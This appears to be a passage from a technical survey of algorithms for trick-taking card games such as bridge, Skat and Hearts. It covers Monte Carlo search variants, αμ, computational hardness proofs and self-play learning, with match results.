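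*Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (Goodman, 2019) addressed the leak by dealing the hidden cards again during a simulation, from the point of view of the player about to act. Hanabi is a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The leak is especially harmful in Hanabi because a simulated partner who already knows their own cards has no use for a hint. Goodman's program won a Hanabi competition in 2018 with a limit of 40 milliseconds per move. This result does not show how well the method would work in a trick-taking game, where players see far fewer of each other's cards.

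### Letting PIMC play out the deal

Recursive Monte Carlo search samples deals as PIMC does but replaces the solver with simulated play. After trying a card in a sampled deal, the program plays the deal to the end. Each simulated player chooses cards with a smaller PIMC search, using only the information they would have at the table.

In Long's ending, the simulated defender does not know which ten the declarer kept and throws the wrong ace about half the time, so the simulations show that the declarer has a chance. A simulated declarer who waits before looking for the queen of spades still has to guess. The simulated players do not adapt from one simulation to the next, so they do not gradually learn the real player's hand. However, they make the same mistakes as PIMC, and the method has no general remedy for non-locality.

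With N sampled deals and A legal cards, PIMC solves N × A positions to choose a card. With L cards left to play and M deals in each smaller search, the recursive program solves up to about N × M × A² × L. This was practical in Skat because Furtak had made the open-card solver 45 times faster than earlier ones in suit games and 58 times faster in grand.

Furtak first tested recursion on artificial game trees with properties like those of Hearts. A best reply to PIMC gained 0.299 points, out of a possible 4, over a pair of games, one from each side. One level of recursion cut this to 0.088 and five levels to 0.055, and further levels made no difference. In trees where players learn little during the game, as in poker, recursion made the program easier to exploit.

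In Skat, Furtak replayed 18,962 deals with Kermit. The recursive version used 160 sampled deals at the first level and 10 at the second. As declarer, it scored about 7 points more per deal than Kermit, or roughly 80 points over a standard list of 36 deals, but took eight times as long. Increasing the first-level sample to 1,600 deals added about 2 more points, whereas Kermit's play hardly improves beyond 160.

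Some of this gain came from playing against Kermit. The recursive program predicts its opponents' moves by running Kermit, so its predictions were unusually accurate in these games. In the artificial trees, the first recursive player won 0.294 points from PIMC, almost as much as a best reply could. A player with a second level of recursion won only 0.175 points, although it was harder to exploit.

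A match against defenders run by XSkat, the simple rule-based program, is a fairer test because Kermit is a poor model of how XSkat plays. The recursive declarer averaged 83.8 points and Kermit averaged 80.7. A declarer that was given the whole deal but chose its cards with a face-up solver averaged 80.9. The recursive program scored higher with less information because it took into account that the defenders could not see every hand.

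It also made more face-up errors than Kermit in the first half of the deal, and its opponents made more of them too. It may have been steering towards positions that are hard to defend, in which case the error counts that Ginsberg and Long used would understate its strength.

Recursion also did better than tree search in Skat. Furtak compared Bernie, a tree-search program that used XSkat to finish its simulations, with a recursive program that also used XSkat. When neither used inference, the recursive program scored 74.1 points per deal as declarer against Bernie, while Bernie scored 61.3 in the same role. The recursive program was about 35 times as fast, though Bernie's code could probably have been made faster. In 2019, Solinas and colleagues still described Furtak's recursive player as the state of the art in Skat.

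### Half a trick per deal in bridge

Bouzy and colleagues applied recursion to bridge in 2020, leaving out bidding and trumps and counting only tricks. Their program played each of 100 deals twice against PIMC, switching sides the second time. PIMC used 100 sampled deals, and larger samples had not improved its play.

The best recursive version used 300 deals at the first level and 100 at the second. It won 0.58 more tricks per deal than PIMC, with a standard error of about 0.15. It took more tricks on 49 deals, the same number on 35 and fewer on 16. Half a trick is a lot in bridge, where one trick often decides a contract. The 0.58 figure is probably a little too high because it was the best result from more than twenty settings, but several neighbouring settings also gained between 0.4 and 0.6. The opponent was again the program that the recursive player used for its predictions.

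These versions were far too slow for normal play. With 100 deals at the first level and 30 at the second, the program took about five hours per deal and gained 0.52 tricks. With only 3 at the second level, it took less than half an hour and gained 0.19.

Bouzy and colleagues also replaced the open-card solver with a player that chooses legal cards at random. This version lost to PIMC by about 2.7 tricks per deal without recursion, but matched it with one level of recursion and enough samples, so a program can play as well as PIMC without an open-card solver.

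In a smaller game with five cards per player, larger samples sometimes made the recursive program worse. It gained 0.24 tricks with 20 deals at each level but lost 0.24 with 60. Bouzy and colleagues could not explain this. Using three levels of recursion brought no improvement over two.

### αμ

Cazenave and Ventos introduced the αμ algorithm in 2019. Unlike recursive search, which simulates imperfect players, αμ returns to the best-defence model, in which the defenders see every card. It searches a few of the declarer's moves ahead, and the declarer has to make the same choice in every deal that is still possible.

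αμ describes the result of a plan by a vector, a list with a 1 for each world where the plan makes the contract and a 0 for each world where it fails. One vector dominates another if it is at least as good in every world and better in at least one. A position's value is a Pareto front, a set of vectors none of which dominates another. A front holds the same information as one of Ginsberg's collections of sets, but αμ can stop early and fill in the remaining results with a face-up solver.

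The depth M is the number of moves the declarer's side makes before the solver takes over. If M is 1, αμ is the same as PIMC. The search combines fronts as follows:

- At the declarer's turn, it puts the vectors from all the possible cards into one front and removes the dominated ones.
- At a defender's turn, it takes one vector from the front after each possible card and keeps the lower result in each world. It does this for every combination, then removes the dominated vectors.

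If a defender's card is impossible in some world, that branch places no limit on the result there.

Suppose a contract depends on which defender holds the queen of spades and which holds the king of hearts. There are four equally likely worlds. West has both cards in world 1, only the queen in world 2, only the king in world 3 and neither in world 4.

South can lead a heart, starting a line of play that fails only if West has both cards. The vector for this line is 0111. South can also lead a club, losing a trick but still able to make the contract. West wins and returns a diamond or a heart, and South must then choose a plan.

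| West's return | South's plan | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond | play West for the ♠Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond | play East for the ♠Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heart | play West for the ♠Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart | play East for the ♠Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heart | play West for the ♥K | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With M = 1, the solver evaluates each world straight after South's lead. If South leads the club, each world has a plan that works whatever West returns, so the club gets the vector 1111 and a score of 1. The heart scores ¾, so PIMC leads the club.

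With M = 2, αμ also searches South's second choice. After the club lead, the front is {1100, 0011} if West returns a diamond and {1100, 0011, 1010} if West returns a heart. Because West chooses the return, the search combines each vector in the first front with each vector in the second. Combining 1100 with itself gives 1100, and combining 0011 with itself gives 0011. The other four combinations give 0000 twice, 1000 and 0010, which are all dominated. The club's front is therefore {1100, 0011}, which is worth ½ because South has to pick one of the two plans. The heart lead is still worth ¾, so αμ leads the heart.

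Keeping several vectors also deals with non-locality, as Ginsberg's collections did in the five-world game. αμ gives the exact answer for the best-defence model if it searches to the end of the deal and includes every world. In practice it uses a sample of worlds and a small M, so it still evaluates later guesses incorrectly. Like the model, it also does not account for deception or the defenders' mistakes.

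### Making αμ faster

Searching deeper can only lower a card's score, because it takes away some of the declarer's freedom to choose differently in different worlds. The search can therefore stop if a card scores as much at depth 2 as the best card did at depth 1, since no other card can do better. It can also skip a defender's position if the solver's first estimate for that position is no better than a front the declarer already has. With a table of earlier results, these two shortcuts reduced the average time per card at depth 3 from 18.7 seconds to 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for PIMC.

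Skipping positions is harder with fronts than with ordinary scores. In the example, 0111 dominates 0011 but not 1100, so the search cannot drop the club on that comparison alone. In 2022, Li, Zanuttini, Cazenave and Ventos published a generalised form of alpha-beta search for partially ordered values like these. *Trick Costs for αµ and New Relatives* (Bounan and Edelkamp, 2024) notes that this form also reuses stored results.

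*Optimizing αµ* added several more cuts. For example, once the search has shown that the declarer must fail in some world, it stops solving that world further down the tree. If only one world still matters, a single face-up solution is enough. Together the changes made the search about three times as fast. Solving the worlds on six processor threads roughly doubled the speed again when the sample was large enough.

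### How much αμ gains

Cazenave and Ventos first tested αμ as declarer against PIMC defenders in three no trumps, a contract to win nine tricks. They chose 500 deals on which PIMC succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time.

| Cards in the deal | Worlds sampled | M = 1 (PIMC) | M = 2 | M = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 20 | 60.2% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| 52 | 40 | 62.4% | 62.4% | 63.2% |
| 36 | 20 | 46.4% | 47.8% | 48.2% |

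These gains are small. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points, though the comparison is somewhat more precise because every version played the same deals. With 52 cards and 20 worlds, αμ chose a different card from PIMC in only 1.3% of decisions at depth 2 and 2.1% at depth 3.

*Optimizing αµ* reports a larger test of 10,000 deals in seven no trumps, where the declarer must win every trick. The last column gives the share of deals won by αμ among those where only one of the two declarers succeeded.

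| αμ compared with | Defenders | Deals with different results | Won by αμ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIMC | PIMC | 757 | 55.1% |
| PIMC | WBridge5 | 687 | 56.9% |
| PIMC | solver that sees all cards | 467 | 64.7% |
| WBridge5 | PIMC | 812 | 56.7% |
| WBridge5 | WBridge5 | 755 | 42.8% |
| WBridge5 | solver that sees all cards | 567 | 69.7% |

Against PIMC defenders, αμ made about 77 more contracts than PIMC in 10,000 deals. The difference is statistically significant but smaller than the table's percentage might suggest. αμ did best against defenders who could see all the cards, as its model assumes. It did worse than WBridge5 when WBridge5 also defended. WBridge5's author suggested that the program, as declarer, partly assumes the defenders will play as it would. Predicting the defenders' play can therefore help a declarer more than a sounder search does.

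Both αμ and PIMC stopped improving as the number of sampled worlds grew, but αμ reached a higher standard of play. It gained from searching two of the declarer's moves ahead, but not from searching a third or fourth. With two moves and 40 worlds, αμ played better than PIMC with 160 worlds and took about as long.

### Points instead of success or failure

Bounan and Edelkamp replaced the 0s and 1s with points so that αμ could play games such as Belote, a French partnership game with 32 cards. They also proposed Fusion, an algorithm that does not assume the other players can see every card.

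In Fusion, each player picks the move with the best average over the worlds that fit their own hand. If two moves tie, the algorithm averages their results in each world. For example, moves with results [2, 5, 3] and [3, 7, 0] in three worlds both average 10/3, so the position gets the value [2.5, 6, 1.5].

Bounan and Edelkamp illustrate the benefit with a two-player ending like Long's. Clubs are trumps, and South has the ace of clubs and the 2 of spades. North has the aces of spades and hearts but does not know the suit of South's low card. If South leads the 2, North wins one trick and South the other. If South leads the trump, North has to throw an ace and picks the wrong one half the time, so South averages 1½ tricks. αμ scores both leads at 1 because it assumes that North knows which ace to keep. Fusion distinguishes the two leads, but it keeps only one result for each world, so it can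 still choose plans that look best locally and combine badly.

The matches did not show that Fusion plays better than PIMC or αμ. Over 100 deals of Belote, played from both sides, Fusion scored 1.5% fewer points than PIMC, and αμ scored 0.2% more. In bridge, Fusion trailed PIMC by 5% and αμ led it by 1.8%. Copies of the same program finished up to 3.5% apart in these tests, so most of the differences could be luck. The programs also searched small samples and finished many lines with random play.

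### Postponing the open-card evaluation

Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave proposed a more general fix, Extended PIMC, in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024). It samples a world, plays d random moves, then estimates the result as if all the cards were visible. Repeating this many times builds a small game tree with an average estimate at each end point. The algorithm then solves this tree with a method that makes the same choice throughout each information set, such as a version of CFR. With d = 1, the algorithm is the same as PIMC.

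Arjonilla and colleagues measure strategy fusion by counting the information sets in which a strategy acts differently in different histories. They prove that increasing the depth never raises this count. If the count is above zero, some greater depth lowers it, and in a finite game some depth brings it to zero.

The proof of the last claim extends the search to the end of the game, where the open-card evaluation is no longer needed. For a full bridge deal, the search could have to cover all 52 cards. The theorem therefore shows that the method would work with unlimited time, but not that searching to a depth of two or three helps. The count also gives harmless and disastrous inconsistencies equal weight, and it does not measure non-locality.

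The experiments covered depths of one to three on five games, with 500 matches per setting. The opponent was PIMC with one second per move, and the tested program had up to 100 seconds, or 1,000 in Dark Hex and Dark Chess. Both programs estimated results by random play instead of solving positions.

| Game | Effect of greater depth |
| --- | --- |
| Dark Chess, 4 × 4 board | with 100 seconds, won 45% at depth 1, 65% at depth 2 and 80% at depth 3 |
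| Dark Hex, 4 × 4 board | close to 100% at depth 3 with 1,000 seconds; depth 2 no better than depth 1 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | clear improvement |
| Battleship, 3 × 3 board | no improvement |
| Two-player trick-taking game | no improvement |

In the first three games, players cannot see some or all of their opponent's moves, so the number of possible positions grows during play. In the trick-taking game, each player had eight of 22 cards and everyone saw each card played. Arjonilla and colleagues had expected depth to help less when moves are public, and using minimax instead of random play made little difference there.

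Reducing strategy fusion does not always make a program stronger. In Dark Chess, depth 2 did worse than ordinary PIMC against a tree-search opponent. Arjonilla and colleagues suggest that the fused strategy happened to work well against that opponent.

### NukkAI's match against world champions

Ventos, Bouzy and Rimbaud worked on αμ and recursion at NukkAI, a company in Paris. In March 2022, its program NooK played a match there against eight bridge world champions. The champions played 800 deals, in 80 sets of ten. On each deal, NooK and a champion separately played the same cards as declarer, against the same computer defenders. NooK scored better in 67 of the 80 sets.

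NooK's win is unlikely to be luck. If each side had an even chance in every set, NooK would be expected to win 40 sets, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and its 67 wins are six standard deviations above that. But the match tested only declarer play, leaving out bidding and defence, where partners exchange information. The defenders were also programs, and *Optimizing αµ* had rated the best bridge programs closer to good amateurs than to professionals. WBridge5's results against its own defence show how much a declarer can gain from anticipating how a program defends. The match also did not separate the effect of NooK's search from that of the rest of the program.

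## Proofs of computational hardness, 1998 to 2026

The computation needed for a complete αμ search grows far too quickly for it to handle a full deal. Computer scientists have asked whether any exact method could avoid this growth.

Complexity theorists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. If the running time is cubic, doubling the input multiplies it by eight. If it doubles with every added card, three more cards have the same effect.

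P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved by a polynomial-time algorithm. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest of these are called PSPACE-complete, and many of them concern two-player games, such as whether one player can win however the other plays. No known algorithm solves any NP-hard or PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time in the worst case.

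### Open cards

In *On the Complexity of Trick-Taking Card Games* (2013), Bonnet, Jamain and Saffidine proved that deciding whether the side on lead can win at least k tricks, with all hands visible, is PSPACE-complete when the numbers of hands, suits and cards per suit can all grow. The problem is in PSPACE because a minimax search needs to store only the current line of play, which is never longer than the number of cards. The result extends to games with trumps and card points because the plain game is a special case of them.

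The proof that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE uses another game, Generalized Geography, in which two players take turns moving a token along arrows between points. The token may not return to a point it has left, and a player who cannot move loses. Working out who wins is PSPACE-complete. The proof gives a quick way to turn any position of this game into a deal with the same winner, so the card problem is at least as hard.

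*The Importance of Rank in Trick-Taking Card Games*, by Bonnet and Saffidine, gives a later and simplest version of the translation, in which each suit has only an ace and a king. Each point becomes a hand and each arrow becomes a suit. The hand at the arrow's start gets that suit's king and the hand at its end gets the ace, so leading the king passes the lead along the arrow.

Suppose team A owns points 1 and 2, team B owns points 3 and 4, and the token starts at 1. There are four arrows.

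| Hand | Team | Suit 1→3 | Suit 1→4 | Suit 3→2 | Suit 4→1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | king | king | | ace |
| 2 | A | | | ace | |
| 3 | B | ace | | king | |
| 4 | B | | ace | | king |

Filler cards bring each hand up to five. Each team also has two hands containing only aces, which beat the other team's fillers. Team A needs three of the five tricks.

In Geography, team A should move to 4, because the only arrow from there leads back to 1. In the card game, hand 1 first leads its ace, which captures hand 4's king, and then leads the king of suit 1→4. Hand 4 wins that trick but has only fillers left to lead, so team A wins the last three tricks with aces and takes four in all. If hand 1 leads the king of suit 1→3 instead, hand 3 wins and passes the lead to hand 2. Hand 2 has only fillers to lead, and team A takes at most two tricks.

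This construction needs two hands for every point. Bonnet and colleagues proved in 2013 that six hands are enough if the number and length of the suits can grow. Their proof turns each point into a suit, and the teams race to establish their suits by losing tricks to the opponents' high cards until their own lower cards become winners. In one building block, a player has to lose three tricks to the 10, 9 and 8 before winning four with lower cards. A team that starts on a suit threatens to win many tricks at once, and the opponents can keep up only by starting on the suit of a neighbouring point.

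With two cards per suit, the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if the question is whether one team can win every trick. The other team then never chooses which suit to lead, but it can still influence the play through its discards. Bonnet and Saffidine took this idea from the squeeze in bridge.

Other restrictions make the problem easy. Wästlund found polynomial algorithms for two hands with a single suit, and for two hands that hold equal numbers of cards in every suit. Bonnet and Saffidine proved that the problem is also polynomial if the number of hands N and the number of cards per suit R are fixed, and only the number of suits s grows. Suits with the same distribution are interchangeable, so a solver only has to count how many suits there are of each type. Each card is in one of the N hands or has already been played, which makes (N + 1)^R types, and the number of search calls is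 at most proportional to

R(s + 1)^((N + 1)^R + 1).

The outer exponent is 10 with two hands and two cards per suit, but over 1.2 billion with four hands and thirteen cards per suit, as in bridge. The algorithm is polynomial in both cases, but the guarantee has no practical use for bridge.

The hardness proofs also do not cover the most natural way to enlarge bridge, keeping four hands and four suits and adding more ranks. Bonnet and Saffidine left open whether the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of suits is fixed.

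### One side that cannot see the cards

For games with hidden cards, the standard results give running time as a function of the size of the game tree, not the number of cards. A polynomial-time algorithm may therefore still have to visit every history in the tree.

Frank and Basin proved that, in the best-defence model, it is NP-complete to decide whether the declarer has a pure strategy that wins in at least w worlds.

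A simple game shows why it is hard to find the pure strategy that wins in the most worlds. In this game, certain pairs of worlds conflict. The defender, who knows the real world, picks a conflicting pair, and the declarer must choose one of its two worlds. The declarer loses only if the real world is the other one. A pure strategy fixes a choice for every pair, so it wins in a given world only if it chooses that world in every pair that includes it. It therefore cannot win in both worlds of a conflicting pair, and the best strategy wins in the largest set of worlds with no conflicts. Finding such a set is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard.

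Each choice is trivial on its own because the two worlds in a pair are equally good, but non-locality makes it hard to fit all the choices together.

A mixed strategy avoids this difficulty. If there are three worlds and every pair conflicts, a pure strategy guarantees a win in only one of them, but a declarer who tosses a coin for each pair wins at least half the time in every world. With mixed strategies, the weights in the sequence-form program can take any value between 0 and 1, and linear programming finds the best ones in time polynomial in the size of the tree. A pure strategy restricts the weights to 0 and 1, which requires integer programming, an NP-hard problem in general.

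Finding the best pure strategy also becomes easy if the declarer knows how the defender chooses moves. That fixes the probability of each world at each position, so the declarer can solve the positions one at a time. Li and colleagues give an algorithm that does this in time proportional to the number of worlds times the size of the tree.

### Partners who cannot share their cards

A partnership treated as one player lacks perfect recall. Carminati and colleagues show that any player with imperfect recall can also be turned into a team, by giving each of the player's information sets to a different partner. Teams and players with imperfect recall are therefore equivalent, so any hardness result for one applies to the other.

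A team can face a hard problem even without opponents. Suppose a referee has a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The referee picks a condition at random and then one of its three variables. The first partner sees only the variable and declares it true or false. The second partner sees only the condition and names one of its variables. They win if the second partner names the variable the referee picked and the first partner's declaration makes the condition true.

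If the two partners could show each other what they see, they could win every time. If they can't, the second partner names the right variable only a third of the time. The team's best chance of winning is one third of the largest share of the conditions that any setting of the variables can satisfy. Finding that share is NP-hard. Estimating the team's best chance to within a certain fixed error is also NP-hard, so an approximate solution can be as hard to find as an exact one.

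How partners randomise matters when they face opponents. They can secretly pick a joint plan at random before the deal (a coordinated strategy), or each can randomise alone (an uncoordinated strategy).

Suppose the first partner sees the result of a coin toss and publicly announces "heads" or "tails". The second partner and an opponent then each guess the result, and the team wins if the partner is right and the opponent is wrong. Let q be the probability of heads given the announcement. If the partners are uncoordinated, the opponent can work out q as well as the second partner can. The second partner should guess heads with probability 1 − q, which gives the team a q(1 − q) chance of winning whatever the opponent guesses. This chance is at most ¼, which it reaches when the announcement reveals nothing.

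If the partners secretly toss another coin to decide whether the announcement will be true or reversed, the second partner always guesses correctly. The opponent learns nothing, so the team wins half the time. In tournament bridge, such a toss would be an undisclosed agreement, so the uncoordinated case is closer to the rules.

Deciding whether a team can guarantee a given payoff against a single opponent with perfect recall is NP-complete for both kinds of strategy. The problem is harder when two teams face each other, as in a bridge auction, because even checking one team's strategy requires finding the other team's best reply, which is itself NP-hard.

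Carminati and colleagues proved that the coordinated version of this problem is complete for the class Δ₂ᴾ, which contains the problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get an instant answer to any question in NP. Any mixture of two coordinated strategies is also a coordinated strategy, so an algorithm can find the best one by asking for best replies a polynomial number of times.

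That method fails because mixing two uncoordinated strategies generally produces one that needs coordination. The uncoordinated version is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems of deciding whether there is an x such that an easily checked condition holds for every y. Here x is one team's strategy and y is the other team's reply. Σ₂ᴾ contains Δ₂ᴾ, and PSPACE contains both. The hardness proofs use teams of at least three players, so they do not directly apply to a game between two pairs.

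### The link with polynomials

The Σ₂ᴾ result allows a small error because the exact probabilities in an uncoordinated strategy may be irrational. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) explain how this happens in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*. If each partner randomises alone, the probability of a line of play is a product of separate probabilities, so the team's expected payoff is a polynomial in those probabilities. Conversely, every polynomial is the expected payoff of some game with imperfect recall.

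In one example, two partners and an opponent each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the others' choices. The team gets n points if all three choose 0, one point if all three choose 1, and nothing otherwise. If the partners independently choose 0 with probabilities x and y, the opponent can hold their expected score to the smaller of nxy and (1 − x)(1 − y). When n is 2, the partners do best with x = y = √2 − 1, which guarantees an expected score of 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343 points. If they could coordinate their choices, they could guarantee ⅔ by both choosing 0 a third of the time and both choosing 1 otherwise.

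Gimbert and colleagues combined games of this type into one in which the team can guarantee at least zero exactly when √a₁ + … + √aₘ ≤ p, where p and every aᵢ are positive integers. This comparison was not known to belong to NP, because the two sides can be so close that telling them apart may take a great many decimal places. The difficulty therefore concerns exact answers and matters little to a card player who would accept a tiny error.

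The paper's strongest hardness results require games in which a player can reach the same information set twice in one play, which puts squares and higher powers into the polynomial. Those results do not apply to bridge, because players know how many cards they have played and so never reach the same information set twice.

Gimbert and colleagues also model a simplified bridge auction in which players must pass after their first turn. They state that a program can find the best strategies for this auction in polynomial time, but they seem to have undercounted the strategies. For an opening bidder with two possible signals and six possible calls, their formula gives 2 × 6 = 12 strategies. A strategy has to choose a call for each signal, so there are 6² = 36. The restriction also stops partners from exchanging information over several rounds of bidding, which one of the paper's examples requires.

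### How much the partners do not share

The graph in *Team Belief DAG* represents the choices of a coordinator who cannot see the partners' cards. Carminati and colleagues prove that the graph has at most |H|(b + 1)^(k+1) links for each team, where |H| is the number of histories, b is the largest number of actions at any information set, and k measures how much information the partners do not share.

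At any moment in the game, we can list the latest information set that each partner might have reached, for every hand they might hold given what both partners know. The longest such list in the game has k entries. At each information set on a list, the team's plan either chooses one of at most b actions or never reaches that set, so there are at most b + 1 possibilities. Together these choices determine which histories are still possible and what the team does next, which gives at most (b + 1)^k combinations.

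In practice k can matter more than the size of the tree. One version of Leduc poker, a small game with one shared card, has 1.3 million histories but a k of only 4. CFR solved it in under 45 seconds, including the time to build the graph. Twelve-card Kuhn poker has only 33,001 histories but a k of 24, and its graph was too large for the computer's memory.

For two teams of two playing hold'em, k is at most 2 × 1,326 = 2,652. In bridge, once the opening lead and dummy are face up, the opening leader could have started with any of 2.7 billion hands and the other defender could have any of 5.4 billion, so k is at least 8.1 billion.

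If the partners remember all their team's actions, as they do in bridge, a program can split each choice of card into a series of yes-or-no choices, which reduces b to 2. That still leaves a factor of 3^k, a number with almost four billion digits. This is an upper limit and the graph might be smaller, but the coordinator's choices do multiply in this way. A single instruction to the second defender must specify a card for each of 5.4 billion hands.

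A better representation is unlikely to remove the exponential growth in every game. In the referee's game, k equals the number of variables, so an algorithm whose running time grew less than exponentially with k would disprove the exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, holds that problems like the referee's take exponential time in the number of variables.

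### What the theorems mean for a 52-card pack

These theorems apply to families of games that grow without limit, but a pack of cards has a fixed size. Bonnet and Saffidine note that if the numbers of suits and ranks are fixed, the number of open-card positions is also fixed, so a program could solve them all in advance and look up the answers. By this standard, open-card bridge is an easy problem, even though the table would need to cover 5.4 × 10²⁸ deals.

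The theorems concern the worst case, so DDS can solve a typical bridge deal in a small fraction of a second even though open-card play is PSPACE-complete in general. A polynomial bound doesn't guarantee a practical solution either. The linear program for two players with perfect recall is polynomial in the size of the game tree, but bridge's tree is too large for any computer to write down.

All the hardness results also depend on unproved assumptions. If P equalled NP, Δ₂ᴾ and Σ₂ᴾ would also equal P, though PSPACE might still be larger. An algorithm could then find a partnership's best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but this would not make bridge solvable, because its tree is too large.

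If the assumptions hold, no single fast method can solve every game with partnerships. A fast method that exploits some special feature of bridge could still exist, but it would have to handle the game's size. A single bridge contract has more than 10²² times as many information sets as all of limit hold'em.

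## Strategies learned by self-play, 2016 to 2026

No computer could store a probability for every information set in bridge, but a program can calculate the probabilities as it needs them. A policy network takes a player's cards, the bids and the play so far, and returns a probability for each possible choice. Its size does not depend on the number of information sets. The network that Rebstock and colleagues trained for Hearts in 2024 has about seven million parameters, while a Hearts player can be dealt 635 billion hands.

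Like the network in Deep CFR, a policy network can handle positions that did not come up in training, but it may make mistakes when a single card changes the right play.

Most of these networks learn by self-play. The program plays against itself and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to good results. Self-play had worked well in backgammon, chess and Go, where nothing is hidden.

### Why self-play can go in circles

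In a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, a program that keeps learning the best reply to its latest version eventually reaches an equilibrium. With hidden cards, it may never reach one. In the five-card game, for example, Ann and Bob keep adapting to each other, and each change improves a player's result against the current opponent, but after four changes both players are back to their original strategies.

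Making smaller changes does not solve the problem. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) studies a common family of learning rules that favour whatever has worked best so far. It proves that the strategies keep returning close to where they began if every action has a positive probability in the equilibrium.

The average strategy can still converge, as it does in counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). Strategies stored in a table are easy to average, but averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their strategies.

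### A second network for the average

In fictitious play, each player repeatedly finds the best reply to the opponent's average strategy so far. In two-player zero-sum games, these average strategies converge to an equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver (2016) based neural fictitious self-play on this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, training a separate network to represent the average strategy.

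Each player has two networks and two memories:

1. At the start of a game, the player chooses the best-reply network with probability 0.1 and the average network otherwise.
2. The first memory stores recent play. The best-reply network uses it to estimate the value of each action.
3. The second memory stores the player's choices from games in which it used the best-reply network. The average network learns to imitate them.

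The second memory has to hold a fair sample of all past choices. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the recent ones, learning broke down.

In Leduc poker, which has six cards, the method's exploitability fell to 0.06, about what exact fictitious play reaches after 1,000 passes through the whole game tree. DQN, a standard learning method that always picks the action with the highest estimated value, remained highly exploitable, and its average strategy did not approach an equilibrium either.

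In two-player limit hold'em, the method lost to the three best programs of a 2014 competition by 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who always folded would have lost 750 thousandths per hand. The networks started with no knowledge of poker strategy.

### Damping the cycle

Another solution is to change the learning rule so that the current strategy converges, which removes the need for an average. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied a rule called magnetic mirror descent. It pulls the strategy towards a fixed strategy ρ, the magnet, which usually makes all actions equally likely. If π(a) is the current probability of action a and q(a) its estimated value, the new probability is proportional to

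[π(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

Here η is the step size and α is the strength of the pull. When α = 0, the rule just moves probability towards actions with higher values.

Suppose the five-card game is again played without the lead of the 5. Ann starts by leading the 3 with probability 0.51 when she holds 3 and 2, and Bob starts by taking or ducking with equal probability. Both players update at the same time with η = 1. Without the pull, Ann's probability drops to about 0.476 after six updates and rises to 0.556 after twelve, and the swings keep growing. With the pull at α = 0.2, her probability is about 0.506 after twelve updates, and the swings die out.

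The pull keeps some probability on bad actions. If we allow Ann to lead the 5 again, the strategies for α = 1 settle with her leading it about 9% of the time when she holds the 5 and 3, although this loses her more than two points. With α = 0.2, she does so only about four times in a million.

Sokota and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games the rule converges exponentially fast to this slightly distorted equilibrium. If η is at most α/L², where L is the size of the largest payoff, a measure of the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα with each update. A weaker pull (a smaller α) reduces the distortion but slows the guaranteed convergence. Halving α also halves the largest permitted η, so the largest permitted ηα falls to a quarter.

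For games with several moves, the proof applies to the weights of the sequence form. A network instead adjusts the probabilities at each information set separately, as in the example with Ann and Bob. This version also converged in four small games, the largest with 9,300 histories, but nobody had proved that it always would.

A program can remove the distortion either by weakening the pull over time or by moving the magnet. Perolat and colleagues proved that solving a series of games, each with the previous solution as its magnet, leads to an equilibrium of the original game. In the small games, both approaches did about as well as ordinary CFR or better, but CFR⁺ was still the strongest.

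Later evidence suggests that specialised methods may be unnecessary. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared learning algorithms over more than 7,000 training runs on five games for which they could compute exploitability exactly. Neural methods based on CFR or fictitious play did no better than generic policy gradient methods, which directly adjust a network to favour actions that turn out better than expected.

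### Searching without sampling deals

Rebstock and colleagues used self-play to train a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, for trick-taking games. The network takes one player's observations in order, first the cards in that player's hand and then each card played, and predicts the next observation and the final score.

GO-MCTS runs a tree search over sequences of what a player observes during the game. On the searching player's turn, the search chooses a card. On other turns, a transformer generates the card that player is likely to play. The program never has to assign the hidden cards to players, so it avoids having to find deals that fit the play so far.

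This also avoids strategy fusion, because worlds that the player cannot tell apart produce the same observations. The simulated opponents need not act on cards they cannot see, so a well-trained transformer should predict that the defender in Long's Skat ending will often throw the wrong ace.

The predictions can be wrong, however, and errors accumulate over a long sequence. The transformer sometimes generates an impossible deal, for example by having a player follow a suit after showing out of it. The program checks for this at the end of a simulation and lowers the scores of the moves that led to it.

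Training for Hearts began with four million deals of random play, followed by ten rounds of self-play. In each round after the first, one player used the latest network and the other three used earlier versions. Training for Skat took 20 rounds. The table shows the difference in points per hand between the new program and the strongest existing programs. Positive numbers favour the new program.

| Game and opponent | Network alone | With search | Time per turn with search | Opponent's time per turn |
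| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts, against xinxin | +0.95 | +1.74 | 25.6 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Skat, against Kermit | −16.31 | −9.84 | 42 seconds | 0.55 seconds |

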